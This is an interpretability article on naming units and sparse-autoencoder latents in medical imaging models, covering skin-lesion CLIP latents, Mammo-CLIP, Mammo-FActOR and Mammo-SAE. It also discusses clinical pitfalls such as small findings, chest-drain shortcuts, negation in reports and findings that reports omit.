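The list of diagnoses probably made the results worse. Lesions that look nearly identical often have the same diagnosis, so subtracting one from another removes most of the information about the diagnosis. With this list, CSP's score fell from 18.19% at $\gamma=0.1$ to 12.17% at $\gamma=1$. The additional names describe smaller details, such as kinds of hair, which are more likely to remain after the subtraction.

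Pairs with a similarity of 0.96 may still look noticeably different to a person. A model trained on skin lesions might give any two dermoscopic images similar vectors, because they all show magnified skin. The paper doesn't report the similarity of randomly paired images. If that were 0.90, for example, much of the 0.96 would come from what all the images have in common, and subtracting the collection's average vector first might make full subtraction safer.

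### A latent for hair and a latent for nail streaks

All the positive images for latent 7065 contained hair. Without contrastive images, every method named it "hair shafts present". When the candidate names included ones that GPT 5.2 had written with contrastive images, CSP and SemanticLens chose "dense scalp hairs", CLIP-Dissect switched to an unrelated name, and Linear Explanations kept a broad name about hair.

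SemanticLens doesn't use contrastive images when it chooses a name, so its success with this latent must come from the better list. Hair may be incidental in a photograph of a mole, but this latent does seem to respond to it, so a rule that discarded every name about hair would have made the result worse.

For latent 13207, several methods selected the name "trichoscopic close-up". Trichoscopy is the magnified examination of hair and scalp, so this name describes the imaging technique. The contrastive images showed the same technique but barely activated the latent. Only CSP selected "longitudinal nail streaks", which describes a feature of the patient's body. Such streaks are often harmless but can be a sign of melanoma under the nail, so this name, unlike "trichoscopic close-up", could matter to a dermatologist.

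The difference here came from the scoring, since the other methods could choose from the same list. However, the researchers selected both latents as examples, and the paper doesn't include a count of how often contrastive images replaced an incidental name with a better one across all 64 latents.

### What carries over to convolutional units

CSP needs only one activation per image, so it can name a convolutional unit once its activation map has been averaged. Bouanani and colleagues did this with ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 on photographs. The contrastive prompt for the language model works the same way for units and latents. The ISIC 2019 scores don't carry over to convolutional units, because that experiment didn't include a convolutional network.

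Suitable contrastive images may be harder to find for a convolutional unit than for a latent. CSP accepts any image that activates the unit or latent less than its average. A latent with an activation of 10 on 1% of the images and 0 on the rest has an average of 0.1, so all its contrastive images have an activation of 0. If a convolutional unit's activations are spread evenly between 0 and 10, the average is 5, and a contrastive image could have an activation of 4.9. That image may well show a weaker version of the pattern the unit detects, and subtracting it would remove part of what the name should describe. A stricter limit would avoid this, but the contrastive images would resemble the positive ones less.

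The best value of $\gamma$ would also need to be tested again. Full subtraction worked best for ResNet-50 on photographs, and half-strength subtraction worked best for the skin latents, but the two experiments differed in both the images and the kind of feature. If the skin latents needed a lower $\gamma$ because dermoscopic images resemble one another, a convolutional skin classifier would need one too.

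WhyLesion-CLIP's latents have no activation map because they re-express a summary of the whole image. A convolutional unit does have one, so a researcher can crop the image to the region where the unit responds before comparing it with words, as FALCON does. If the unit responds to a streak in the middle of a nail, cropping removes a hair or a black circle at the edge of the picture. It can't remove a hair that lies across the streak or change the fact that the picture is a close-up, so contrastive images would still be useful.

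## Naming combinations of units: mass and calcification in Mammo-CLIP

Contrastive images help choose between two names for a unit, but neither name is right if the unit is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to two unrelated patterns. Its top-activating images may still all show the same pattern, because one can activate the unit more strongly than the other.

Here are invented activations for two units in a mammogram network:

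| What the patch shows | Unit A | Unit B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calcifications | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| A mass | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Ordinary tissue | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the probing set has at least 100 patches with calcifications, unit A's top 100 patches all show calcifications, so the name "calcification" fits them all. On a new mammogram, a reader would then take an activation of 6 as a sign of calcium even if the patch shows a mass. Giving the unit both names, as MAMMI might, is more accurate, but an activation of 6 still wouldn't show which finding is present. The difference A − B responds only to calcifications, so "calcification" is a better name for this combination than for unit A.

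Two methods look for such combinations in the Mammo-CLIP network. Mammo-FActOR searches for units that are associated with a finding mentioned in radiologists' reports. Mammo-SAE learns thousands of combinations without using any names, then checks which combinations respond to a finding.

### How Mammo-CLIP learned from reports

In *Mammo-CLIP*, Ghosh, Poynton and colleagues (2024) trained the first vision-language model for mammograms, using 25,355 screening mammograms and 13,829 patient-report pairs from the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center. All the examinations were in BI-RADS categories 0 to 2 (incomplete, negative and benign), so the training data included none that a radiologist had placed in the suspicious categories, 4 and 5.

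The image encoder is an EfficientNet initialized with ImageNet weights. The larger version, B5, has 2,048 units in its last layer. It processes mammograms at 1520 × 912 pixels, while the ordinary CLIP model used for comparison takes 224 × 224. If the breast is 20 cm tall and fills the image's height, a half-millimetre speck is about four pixels wide at the higher resolution and about half a pixel wide at the lower one.

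CLIP's training compares one image with one text. Mammo-CLIP's training uses two of each per patient, usually the two standard views of the breast and two sections of the report, and raises the similarity of every pair among the four. In their reply to reviewers, Ghosh and colleagues report that using only the original image-text pairs reduced lesion detection performance by 15% and classification performance by 13%.

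One version of the model was also trained on VinDr-Mammo. A radiologist wrote templates that turn the dataset's findings into sentences, such as one about a suspicious mass in the lower inner right breast. The list of adjectives for masses in Ghosh and colleagues' supplement includes "spiculated" and "new", although a single mammogram can't show that a mass is new. If the templates attached such adjectives regardless of what the image showed, the text encoder would have learned to treat them as nearly interchangeable. This might partly explain the keyword problem in Mammo-CLIP Dissect, where "stable calcification" and "benign calcification" both ranked highly for one unit.

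Ghosh and colleagues tested this version on VinDr-Mammo in three ways:

| Finding | Comparing the image with phrases | Simple classifier on the frozen encoder | Encoder retrained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calcification (AUC) | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Mass (AUC) | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Density (accuracy) | 0.15 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The image encoder clearly represents calcifications, since a simple classifier using its features can detect them with an AUC of 0.96. Comparing images with the phrases "calcification" and "no calcification" works much less well, with an AUC of 0.62 when chance is 0.5. Mammo-CLIP Dissect also relies on comparing images with phrases, which is a reason to be cautious about its names. However, the calcification test may be somewhat harder than naming, because it requires the text encoder to handle the word "no".

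### Mammo-FActOR: from a finding to its units

Mammo-FActOR, which Ghosh and colleagues introduced in the same paper, looks for units that match a given finding, whereas most naming methods look for a word that describes a given unit. It takes the report sentences that mention the finding and turns each one into a vector. A small trained network turns the image encoder's activation maps into one vector per unit. A unit's similarity to a sentence is the inner product of their vectors.

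Training adjusts the small network and leaves the image encoder unchanged. For one unit and one mammogram $x$ that shows the finding, the loss is

$$-\log\frac{e^{s(x)/\tau}}{e^{s(x)/\tau}+\sum_{x'}e^{s(x')/\tau}}$$

where $s(x)$ is the unit's similarity to the sentence on that mammogram, and $x'$ runs over mammograms without the finding. The constant $\tau$ controls how much small differences count. The full loss adds this up over all units, findings and mammograms that show them.

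If $\tau$ is 1 and the loss compares one mammogram that shows a mass with two that don't, a unit with a similarity of 2 on the first and 0 on the others has a loss of about 0.24. A unit with the same similarity on all three has a loss of about 1.10, whatever that similarity is. The loss is therefore low only for a unit whose similarity is higher for mammograms with a mass than for those without. Ghosh and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.007, so a difference of 0.01 in similarity changes the ratio of the exponentials about fourfold.

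The top three units were 1305, 1546 and 1125 for masses, and 1150, 1782 and 2005 for calcifications. In the example images in Ghosh and colleagues' supplement, the maps of units 1305 and 1150 are active inside the radiologists' boxes.

To locate a finding, Mammo-FActOR multiplies each unit's activation map by the unit's similarity and adds up the results. Adding maps can make the unwanted responses of polysemantic units weaker relative to the response they share. Suppose three units each have an activation of 5 on a mass, but one responds equally strongly to nipples, another to lymph nodes and the third to skin folds. Their sum is 15 on the mass and 5 at each of the other places.

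The researchers kept the strongest 5% of each combined map, drew boxes around the separate regions and compared them with VinDr-Mammo's boxes. They scored the result with average precision, which is high when most predicted boxes are right and most of the radiologists' boxes are found. A perfect score is 1. A predicted box counted as right if its IoU with a radiologist's box exceeded a cut-off:

| Finding | Average precision, IoU above 0.25 | Average precision, IoU above 0.50 |
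|---|---|---|
| Mass | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Calcification | 0.25 | 0.17 |

These scores are for the B5 encoder, and the smaller B2 encoder did worse on all four. At the stricter cut-off, a detector that used the frozen B5 encoder and was trained on the radiologists' boxes scored 0.35 to 0.39 for masses and 0.17 for calcifications. Mammo-FActOR did about as well without training on any boxes. But the comparison may overstate its performance, because the paper doesn't specify whether its test included mammograms without a finding, where every predicted box would be wrong.

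All these scores are for the weighted sum of many units. The evidence that unit 1305 alone detects masses is a few example images. Mammo-FActOR also can't rule out that the unit is polysemantic. It can show that unit 1305 is associated with masses, but a unit that also responds to nipples could pass the same test if nipples are equally common in mammograms with and without a mass.

### What a sparse autoencoder does

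Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder to look for combinations of units without starting from a finding. An ordinary autoencoder compresses its input into fewer numbers, then tries to reconstruct the input from them. As *Position* (2025) explains, a sparse autoencoder may use more numbers than the input has, but only a few of them can be nonzero at once. These numbers are called latents, like those that Bouanani and colleagues named in a skin-lesion model.

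Let $x$ be the list of all the units' activations at one position in the image. The encoder computes each latent as a weighted sum of these activations and replaces negative results with zero. The decoder then computes a reconstruction of $x$ as a weighted sum of the latents:

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z$$

Training adjusts both sets of weights to minimise

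$$\|\hat{x}-x\|^2+\lambda\sum_t |z_t|$$

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second penalises large latents and makes most of them zero.

The earlier example of units A and B shows how this can separate patterns. Suppose one latent equals A − B, or zero if that is negative, and another equals B. The two latents are then 8 and 0 for a calcification patch, and 0 and 6 for a mass patch. The decoder can reconstruct both patches exactly if the first latent adds only to unit A and the second adds equally to both.

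The autoencoder could also reconstruct both patches exactly by using A and B as latents. But the mass patch would then have latent values of 6 and 6, which add up to 12 instead of 6, so the second term of the loss is lower with one latent per pattern. The loss doesn't depend on whether a latent represents a mass or a calcification, so a latent can just as well represent the edge of the breast or a fault in the scanner.

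### Mammo-SAE

In *Mammo-SAE*, Nakka (2025) trained a single sparse autoencoder on VinDr-Mammo, using the last layer of Mammo-CLIP's B5 image encoder after the encoder had been fine-tuned on suspicious calcifications. The autoencoder re-expresses the layer's 2,048 units as 16,384 latents. Nakka used it for the original Mammo-CLIP encoder and two fine-tuned versions, one for masses and one for suspicious calcifications. Counting the original once for each task gives four networks.

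The reconstructions kept most of the information that the classifiers need. For masses, replacing the real activations with reconstructed ones lowered the AUC from 0.856 to 0.855 in the fine-tuned network and from 0.786 to 0.763 in the original one. The second drop is slightly larger than the paper's stated limit of 2%. The paper doesn't report how many latents are active at a typical position, so it is hard to know how sparse the representation is.

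To connect latents with a finding, Nakka averaged each latent's activation over every position in every training image that showed the finding, then ranked the latents by this average. Small findings are at a disadvantage here, as they are when researchers reduce a unit's activation map to its mean. In this invented example, each image has 1,000 positions:

| Latent | Average with calcifications | Average without | Difference |
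|---|---|---|---|
| Specks: 10 at four positions | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Background: 0.1 everywhere | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |

The background latent ranks first, although it has nothing to do with calcifications. Ranking by the difference between the two averages would put the speck latent first. Nakka mentions other scores, based on entropy or standard deviation, but didn't test them.

### Overlap with the radiologists' boxes

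Nakka then tested each of the top ten latents separately against VinDr-Mammo's boxes, which played no part in training. As with Mammo-FActOR, the boxes came from the strongest 5% of each map, and the IoU cut-off was 0.25. The averages in this table follow from the ten published scores:

| Finding | Network | Best latent | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious calcification | fine-tuned | 0.278 | 0.107 |
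| Suspicious calcification | original | 0.085 | 0.033 |
| Mass | fine-tuned | 0.316 | 0.168 |
| Mass | original | 0.053 | 0.028 |

Scores varied widely between latents. In the network fine-tuned for masses, the first four latents scored about 0.3 each, while three others scored zero. The paper's text describes the overlap as good for calcifications and weak for masses. In its calcification example, seven of ten latents were strongly active inside the boxes. Over the whole dataset, however, the overlap scores were higher for masses than for calcifications.

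Calcifications may score low partly because of how the test works. If the strongest 5% of a map forms one region, a radiologist's box that covers less than 1.25% of the image can't reach an IoU of 0.25 with it. A small cluster of specks would then count as a miss even if the latent responded in the right place.

Mammo-FActOR's combined maps scored 0.45 for masses and 0.25 for calcifications at the same cut-off, on an encoder that had not been fine-tuned. Single latents came close to these scores only after fine-tuning. A weighted sum of many units has an advantage over a single latent, so comparing single latents with single units would be more useful. Nakka doesn't report scores on this test for individual units such as 1305 and 1150, so there is no direct evidence that Mammo-SAE's latents match masses or calcifications better than the network's own units do.

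### Switching latents on and off

Good overlap doesn't show that a classifier uses a latent, so Nakka also changed the latents and measured the change in AUC. In one experiment, he set all latents to zero except the top ones for images with and without the finding. Keeping the top ten for each group (at most 20 latents, or about 0.12% of the total) nearly restored the original AUC in several cases.

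In the opposite experiment, he set the top latents to zero and kept the rest. The AUC dropped sharply once he had removed more than ten. The paper shows both results as curves and doesn't give exact values.

The first experiment is good evidence that a small group of latents contains most of the information these classifiers need. The second is harder to interpret because the latents in the group have the highest average activations, so removing them also removes a large part of the reconstruction. The AUC might fall simply because the classifier receives activations unlike any it was trained on. A useful control would be to remove ten equally active latents whose activations don't differ between images with and without the finding.

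Both experiments also change whole groups of latents, so they can't show which latent in a group matters. A group could contain one latent that detects calcification well and nine that respond to background.

### The background latent

At least one of the top latents responds to background. After fine-tuning for suspicious calcifications, latent 13867 became the highest-ranked, and it was active inside the radiologist's box in the paper's example. Latent 15699 was also highly active, but outside the box. Its average activation was high in both the original and the fine-tuned network, whether or not the image showed a suspicious calcification.

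Nakka concludes that the model partly relies on confounding features, but I don't think the averages show this. A latent that adds the same amount to every image's score doesn't change the order of the scores, and the AUC depends only on their order. To mislead a classifier, a background feature usually has to be more common in one group of images, as a chest drain is in X-rays with a pneumothorax. Latent 15699 could still affect individual images, but testing this would require switching off that latent alone.

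This latent is still a useful finding for anyone naming features, because a method that used only the ranking might have called it "suspicious calcification".

### What fine-tuning changed

Fine-tuning widened the difference in the latents' average activations between images with and without a finding, and it raised the overlap scores. The average score over the top ten rose from 0.033 to 0.107 for suspicious calcifications and from 0.028 to 0.168 for masses. Nakka suggests that the original network often relies on irrelevant background regions.

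The autoencoder could explain some of the difference, because it learned from a fine-tuned network's activations and its latents may fit the original network less well. The mass results support this, since using the reconstruction lowered the AUC by 0.023 in the original network and by 0.001 in the fine-tuned one. Training a second autoencoder on the original network would show how much of the improvement comes from fine-tuning.

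### Whether latents are worth naming

Separating the patterns that a polysemantic unit mixes would make naming more accurate, but this layer has eight times as many latents as units. A radiologist who spent two minutes on each of the 16,384 latents would need about 546 hours to name them all. Naming only the top ten latents for each finding saves nearly all of this time but, as Nakka acknowledges, can miss others that matter.

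The latents' names also apply only to Nakka's autoencoder. Everyone who downloads the same version of Mammo-CLIP gets the same unit 1305, but in a second autoencoder trained from different starting weights, the number 13867 could refer to a different latent, or the patterns could be divided among the latents differently. Nakka trained only one autoencoder, so the paper doesn't show how many latents would reappear in another.

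The study covers two findings, mass and calcification, in one layer of one model. Both terms are among the most common in mammography reports, and VinDr-Mammo has bounding boxes for both. Identifying latents for architectural distortion or skin thickening would be a harder test.

### Naming latents automatically

Naming thousands of latents requires automation. In *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) automated it for UNI2, a model trained on microscope images of tissue. Their sparse autoencoder had only 768 latents, half the number of values in its input, so a sparse autoencoder doesn't always increase the number of things to name.

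GPT-4.1, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, named each latent after seeing images that activated it and images that didn't. It then used only that name to predict which of up to 200 new images activated the latent. Its average F1 score was between 60.5% and 69.9%, depending on how the researchers chose and arranged the images, compared with 50% for guessing.

Showing images chosen at random from the upper 60% of activating images worked better than showing the most strongly activating ones (69.9% versus 63.6%). Meissen and colleagues describe a latent for pale staining that may respond most strongly to empty slides, which are pale but don't show what pale tissue looks like. Methods that rely on top-activating images could therefore use unrepresentative examples.

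Similar contrastive images didn't help, unlike in the skin-lesion experiment. Names scored 68.4% with randomly chosen contrastive images and 67.8% without any, a difference too small to be reliable. The score fell to about 64% with real images chosen to differ mainly in the pattern of interest, and to 60.5% with artificially generated ones. The researchers suspect that real pairs of images that differ in only one pattern are rare, and that it is often unclear what the opposite of a pattern such as "dense cellular architecture" would look like.

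Some individual names scored very well, including "high nuclear density" and "blurred tissue architecture", both at 0.95. The second describes a fault in the images, so its high score is a warning that UNI2 may represent image faults as well as tissue.

A middling score is more ambiguous. Suppose a latent detects one pattern perfectly but is named after another, and 70% of the images with each pattern also show the other. The wrong name then scores about 0.70, the same as the right name would for a latent that detects its pattern with an F1 of 0.70. Meissen and colleagues derive this result and warn that their score can't rule out a correlated pattern.

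## What clinical images and reports change

Everyday photographs suit Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect well, for reasons that often don't hold for clinical images and reports. A bus, for example, is large and can be recognised from one picture. It's easy to find pictures of buses without the things that often accompany them, and a caption with the word "bus" usually belongs to a picture of one.

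### Small findings and coarse maps

The X-rays in ChestX-ray14 are 1,024 pixels wide. A network such as DenseNet-121 usually receives them at 224 × 224 pixels, and its last convolutional layer produces 7 × 7 activation maps. Each cell therefore corresponds to 32 pixels of the reduced image in each direction, or about 146 pixels of the original. If the X-ray shows an area 40 cm wide, each cell corresponds to a region about 5.7 cm across.

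A lung nodule is at most 3 cm wide by definition, and many are smaller than 1 cm. If a unit marks only the cell containing a round 1 cm nodule, its IoU with the nodule's outline is about 0.024, which is below Network Dissection's cut-off of 0.04. By contrast, a bus that fills a quarter of a photograph covers about 12 of the 49 cells.

Calcifications are much smaller than nodules. This table assumes that the last layer's maps are 32 times coarser than the network's input, as they are in DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet:

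| Image | Input size | Width of one cell | Finding | Share of the cell it fills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, 40 cm wide | 224 pixels | 5.7 cm | 1 cm nodule | 2.4% |
| Mammogram, 20 cm tall | 224 pixels | 2.9 cm | 0.5 mm speck | 0.02% |
| Mammogram, 20 cm tall | 1,520 pixels | 4.2 mm | 0.5 mm speck | 1.1% |

A unit with a coarse map can still detect something small, because earlier layers have finer maps and pass on what they detect, but the coarse map makes the unit hard to match with an outline. A small input image is a more serious problem, because a speck narrower than a pixel may leave nothing for any unit to detect.

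Mammo-CLIP reduces the problem by using a larger input. Lu and Perer instead cut mammograms into squares 512 pixels wide to save memory. At 0.07 mm per pixel, a common resolution for mammograms, each square covers 3.6 cm and a half-millimetre speck is about seven pixels wide. But a network that receives only one square can't have a unit that detects calcifications spread across a large part of the breast, or a difference between the two breasts.

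Naming units in an earlier layer would give finer maps, but those units tend to respond to simpler patterns. Scale is less of a problem in dermoscopic photographs because the lesion usually fills much of the picture.

### Findings with a degree but no outline

Nobody can outline breast density, and labelling the whole image "dense", as Broden does with scenes, doesn't work well with Network Dissection. If 28% of mammograms count as dense (the lower of the two readers' figures in the density study described earlier), a unit's IoU with "dense" can't exceed 0.5/28, or about 0.018, because its mask covers only about 0.5% of all pixels.

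CLIP-Dissect needs no outline, but it relies on top-activating images, which don't show how a unit responds to intermediate degrees of density. Here are invented activations for two units:

| Dense tissue in the breast | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 0 |
| 30% | 3 | 0 |
| 50% | 5 | 0 |
| 70% | 7 | 7 |

Units A and B both respond most strongly to the densest breasts, so the name "extremely dense" could apply to both. But unit A's response rises with density across the whole range, while unit B responds only to extremely dense breasts.

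Regression concept vectors can represent concepts that have a degree. Graziani, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2020), in *Concept attribution*, start with a number that someone can measure in each image, such as the area of the cell nuclei. They then look for a weighted sum of a layer's activations that predicts this number:

$$c(x)=v\cdot\Phi(x)+\text{error}$$

Here $c(x)$ is the measured value for image $x$, and $\Phi(x)$ lists the layer's activations, with each unit's map reduced to one number. The vector of weights, $v$, is the regression concept vector. $R^2$ measures the quality of the fit as the share of the variation in the measurements that the weighted sum predicts. It is 1 for a perfect prediction and zero or less for one that is no better than always guessing the mean.

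Graziani and colleagues tested the method on a network that detects tumours in microscope images of breast tissue. In the deepest layer they examined, $R^2$ for the area of the nuclei was 0.60 when they reduced each map to its maximum, and 0.46 when they kept every position. For a network that grades a disease of the retina in premature babies, $R^2$ for the width of the blood vessels reached 0.80.

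The fit was poor for nuclear elongation. Measuring the fit is an advantage over methods that always return their best match, because a low $R^2$ indicates that the layer may not represent the concept, at least not in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

Graziani and colleagues also measured how the output changes when the activations move in the direction of $v$, because a good fit doesn't show that the network uses the concept. They combined this with $R^2$ into a score scaled between −1 and 1. The area of the nuclei scored only 0.10, while one measure of texture scored −1, meaning that higher values of it made the network less likely to predict a tumour.

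A regression concept vector describes a whole layer, so it doesn't name individual units. It can also overfit when there are many units and few images. In the first layer of the tissue network, which has 64 units, $R^2$ for the area of the nuclei was 0.34, but adjusting for the number of units lowered it to 0.16.

To name units, a researcher could fit the regression to one unit at a time. In the invented example, $R^2$ is 1 for unit A and 0.60 for unit B. This would require a density measurement for each mammogram, which existing software can provide. It would not require outlines. The same approach could test a supposed cardiomegaly unit against the ratio of heart width to chest width.

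### Findings that one image can't show

Radiologists often write reports using images that the network doesn't receive, whereas a person captioning a photograph usually sees the same image that the network receives. For example, a radiologist must compare a calcification with an earlier mammogram to call it "stable", and other findings require a second view or a different kind of scan.

Brain MRI is an extreme case because one report covers several sequences, which are sets of images taken with different settings. Wood, Kafiabadi and colleagues (2020), in *Labelling imaging datasets on the basis of neuroradiology reports*, note that tiny bleeds (microhaemorrhages) are sometimes visible only on sequences sensitive to traces of blood. If a labelling model learns from the reports but receives only a sequence that doesn't show these bleeds, it may associate "microhaemorrhage" with something else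 that is common in the same patients, such as age-related changes in the brain's white matter. A unit that detects those changes could then be named "microhaemorrhage".

Wood and colleagues also checked how much information a neuroradiologist loses by seeing only two common sequences. For 250 examinations, judgements of "normal" or "abnormal" from these two agreed with judgements from all the sequences 97.8% of the time. This is reassuring for a general name such as "abnormal", but less so for specific ones, because a scan would be judged abnormal from a visible stroke even if the two sequences missed a bleed.

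One remedy is to delete references to earlier scans from the reports before training. *Bringing CLIP to the Clinic* (Ko and Park, 2025) used a language model to do this for chest X-ray reports. Another is to give the model the earlier scan. BioViL-T, a chest X-ray model, takes the patient's previous X-ray as well as the current one.

Researchers who name units could apply the first remedy to the concept set by marking each phrase with the images it requires and excluding phrases that need images the target network never receives. They could also keep some of those phrases as decoys, since any unit given one has certainly been misnamed.

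### Drains and diseases

In natural images, spiders and webs often appear together, but anyone can photograph a web without a spider. In clinical images, some diseases and devices appear together because doctors use the device to treat the disease. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) reports that most of the X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" in its data contain a chest drain. A classifier is most useful for untreated patients, who have no drain. In that study, a DenseNet-121 had an AUC of 0.94 for pneumothorax with a drain and 0.77 without.

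The same problem can affect labelling models. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, studied MedCLIP, which Kim and colleagues used to name units in MAMMI. They left MedCLIP's image encoder unchanged and trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the outputs of its layers. On 25,596 test X-rays, the final probe's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without.

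This gap is much smaller than the earlier one, but it doesn't show that MedCLIP relies less on drains. Pedersen and colleagues seem to have split the X-rays without pneumothorax by drain as well. According to their labels, 63% of the X-rays with pneumothorax and 46% of those without it contained a drain. These are the AUCs that a unit responding only to drains would have:

| Comparison | AUC with drains | AUC without drains |
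|---|---|---|
| With X-rays that have no pneumothorax but the same drain status | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| With all X-rays that have no pneumothorax | 0.77 | 0.27 |

The first comparison shows no gap, even though the unit detects only drains. A small gap between such groups is therefore weak evidence that a model ignores drains.

The drain labels are also unreliable. Pedersen and colleagues took the labels for X-rays without pneumothorax from an automatic classifier. They looked at five X-rays and found drains in three that were labeled "no drain".

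If MedCLIP places X-rays with drains close to the word "pneumothorax", it could give that name to a unit that detects drains, in any network. Such units are probably most common in late layers, where most researchers look for units to name. Earlier experiments with artificial marks suggested that small, localised shortcuts appear in late layers and image-wide noise in early ones. In MedCLIP, the probes' confidence on X-rays with pneumothorax rose sharply only from the 13th of 16 blocks, but it did so with or without drains, so the rise isn't specific to them.

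*Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays* (2020) describes a pneumothorax classifier that did about as well on X-rays without drains, while the AUC of other models fell by 5.3% to 8.8%. It also describes a separate classifier that detects standard chest tubes with an AUC of 0.977. Researchers could use such a classifier to build a probing set with enough untreated pneumothoraces, and enough drains in patients without pneumothorax, to tell whether a neuron detects pneumothorax or drains.

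### "No effusion"

Radiology reports constantly list what is missing from an image, which ordinary captions seldom do. Vision-language models handle such statements badly. In *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) tested CLIP on choosing the correct description of everyday photographs from four options, where guessing would be right 25% of the time. CLIP was right 82% of the time when the correct description named something present, but only 3% of the time when it described something as absent.

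CLIP did worse than guessing because models like it often match images to sentences that describe a visible thing as absent. "This image does not include a dog" contains "dog", so it matches a picture of a dog quite well if "not" has no effect on the match.

Ko and Park tested chest X-ray models in a similar way. They took a real report, removed a finding that was present, and inserted a sentence denying it. Each model had to choose between the true report and the altered one, so guessing would give 50%. On reports from MIMIC-CXR, the results were:

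| Model | True report chosen |
|---|---|
| GLoRIA | 50.0% |
| BioViL | 60.5% |
| BioViL-T | 64.3% |
| CXR-CLIP | 78.3% |

Training on altered reports raised the score of Ko and Park's basic model from 75.4% to 97.3%. They suspected that the model had learned to recognise unnatural negations instead of their meaning, so in a second test they removed the finding without denying it. On that test, the same training slightly lowered the score, from 72.4% to 71.7%. Their full method, which also allows for reports with similar meanings, scored 96.5% on the first test and 80.1% on the second.

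In *NAST*, Abbasi, Taghipour and Beheshti (2026) compared negated descriptions with positive ones meant to describe the same thing. With help from two radiologists, they paired "no pleural effusion" with "sharp costophrenic angles" and "no cardiomegaly" with "normal heart size". All seven medical models they tested, including MedCLIP, did worse with the negated wording. For the general CLIP model the gap was 15.4 percentage points, and training on negated captions reduced it to 2.8.

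The pairs aren't perfectly equivalent. "Aerated alveoli", their alternative to "no pneumonia", could also describe the healthy part of an infected lung, and "device-free chest" still expresses an absence. But the positive phrases are useful for naming. For example, "sharp costophrenic angles" describes something a unit could respond to, whereas a labelling model may barely distinguish "no effusion" from "effusion". SAND's "No findings" label for normal X-rays has the same weakness as "no effusion".

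Negation can also make single words such as "effusion" less informative about the image. Suppose 40 of 200 patients have an effusion and all 40 of their reports mention it. Another 60 reports contain "no effusion". A model that ignores "no" will find the word in the reports of all 40 patients with an effusion and in 60 of the other 160, or 37.5%. If every report mentioned effusion, whether present or absent, such a model could learn nothing about the image from the word.

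Standard phrases in reports also create conflicts in training. Ko and Park found that "No acute cardiopulmonary process" was the entire report 15,829 times in the MIMIC training data. When two healthy patients in a batch have identical reports, CLIP's usual training raises the similarity between each image and its own report but lowers the similarity between that image and the other patient's report, which has the same words. Ko and Park reduce this conflict by treating reports with similar meanings as partial matches.

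### Hedges and partial denials

"No large effusion" does not rule out a small one, and "possible effusion" means that an effusion may or may not be present. A list of single nouns reduces both phrases to "effusion".

Abbasi and colleagues included statements denying a finding's location or severity in their training data. In one of their tests, a model had to choose the right description of an X-ray from about five to seven, some of which differed only in side or severity. CLIP's accuracy rose from 24.6% to 55.6% after training, so it was still wrong almost half the time. They left uncertain findings out of this data, so the result is little evidence of how the model handles hedged wording.

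Software that turns reports into labels needs a rule for uncertain findings. In one test, *German CheXpert Chest X-ray Radiology Report Labeler* (2023) counted uncertain findings as positive and findings that the report didn't mention as negative. The same study trained a pneumothorax classifier that had an AUC of 0.934 with labels that several readers assigned by hand and 0.858 with labels extracted from reports. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of uncertain wording, but it shows that a classifier can perform worse when trained on report labels instead of manual ones.

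### Findings that reports leave out

A radiologist writes a report to answer a doctor's question, so it isn't a complete inventory of the image. Wood and colleagues measured how much this matters in brain MRI. Neuroradiologists labelled 250 examinations for 12 kinds of finding, once from the report and once from the images. They labelled another 250 as normal or abnormal in the same two ways. This table shows some of the results, with the labels from the images as the standard:

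| Finding | Sensitivity of report labels | Specificity of report labels |
|---|---|---|
| Any abnormality | 98.7% | 96.6% |
| Mass | 97.9% | 93.6% |
| Acute stroke | 94.4% | 99.5% |
| Vascular abnormality | 83.3% | 88.4% |
| Hydrocephalus (excess fluid in the brain) | 70.0% | 99.6% |
| Haemorrhage | 69.2% | 99.6% |
| Abnormality outside the skull | 60.0% | 94.7% |

Sensitivity, the share of findings visible in the images that the report labels also include, was 69.2% for haemorrhage, so the labels missed about three in ten. This figure is imprecise because it could come from as few as nine out of 13 cases. Specificity, the share of examinations without a finding that the labels also mark as not having it, was lowest for vascular abnormalities. The labels included a vascular abnormality in 11.6% of the examinations where the images showed none.

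Most of the missed findings were absent from the report. Neuroradiologists often leave out a minor finding when there is a more serious one, or write mainly about what the referring doctor wants to know. After a brain tumour operation, for example, they nearly always mention whether the tumour has returned but may omit changes caused by radiotherapy. They may also stop searching once they have found one or two abnormalities.

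These omissions aren't random, so they could bias the names. If reports mention large bleeds more often than tiny ones, a labelling model will learn "haemorrhage" mostly from large bleeds. A unit that detects tiny bleeds may then get a name other than "haemorrhage".

Radiologists are less likely to omit an urgent finding from a report. In *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays*, software compared 20,000 chest X-ray studies with their reports and flagged possible omissions, and a radiologist confirmed nine missed pneumothoraces. The true number may be higher because the software can also miss some.

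### Too few experts, reports and labelling models

Bau and colleagues could ask crowd workers whether a unit's images showed a lamp, but for medical images, even doctors from a neighbouring specialty may not be accurate enough. Wood and colleagues spent six months training a stroke physician and neurologist with ten years' experience to sort brain MRI reports into normal and abnormal. The doctor identified only 77.2% of the abnormal ones. A radiology trainee with the same amount of training identified 64.4% of findings, averaged over 12 categories.

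The neurologist and the trainee still agreed fairly well on those categories (kappa = 0.64). Agreement between two readers is therefore not enough to show that a unit's name is right, because both may miss the same things.

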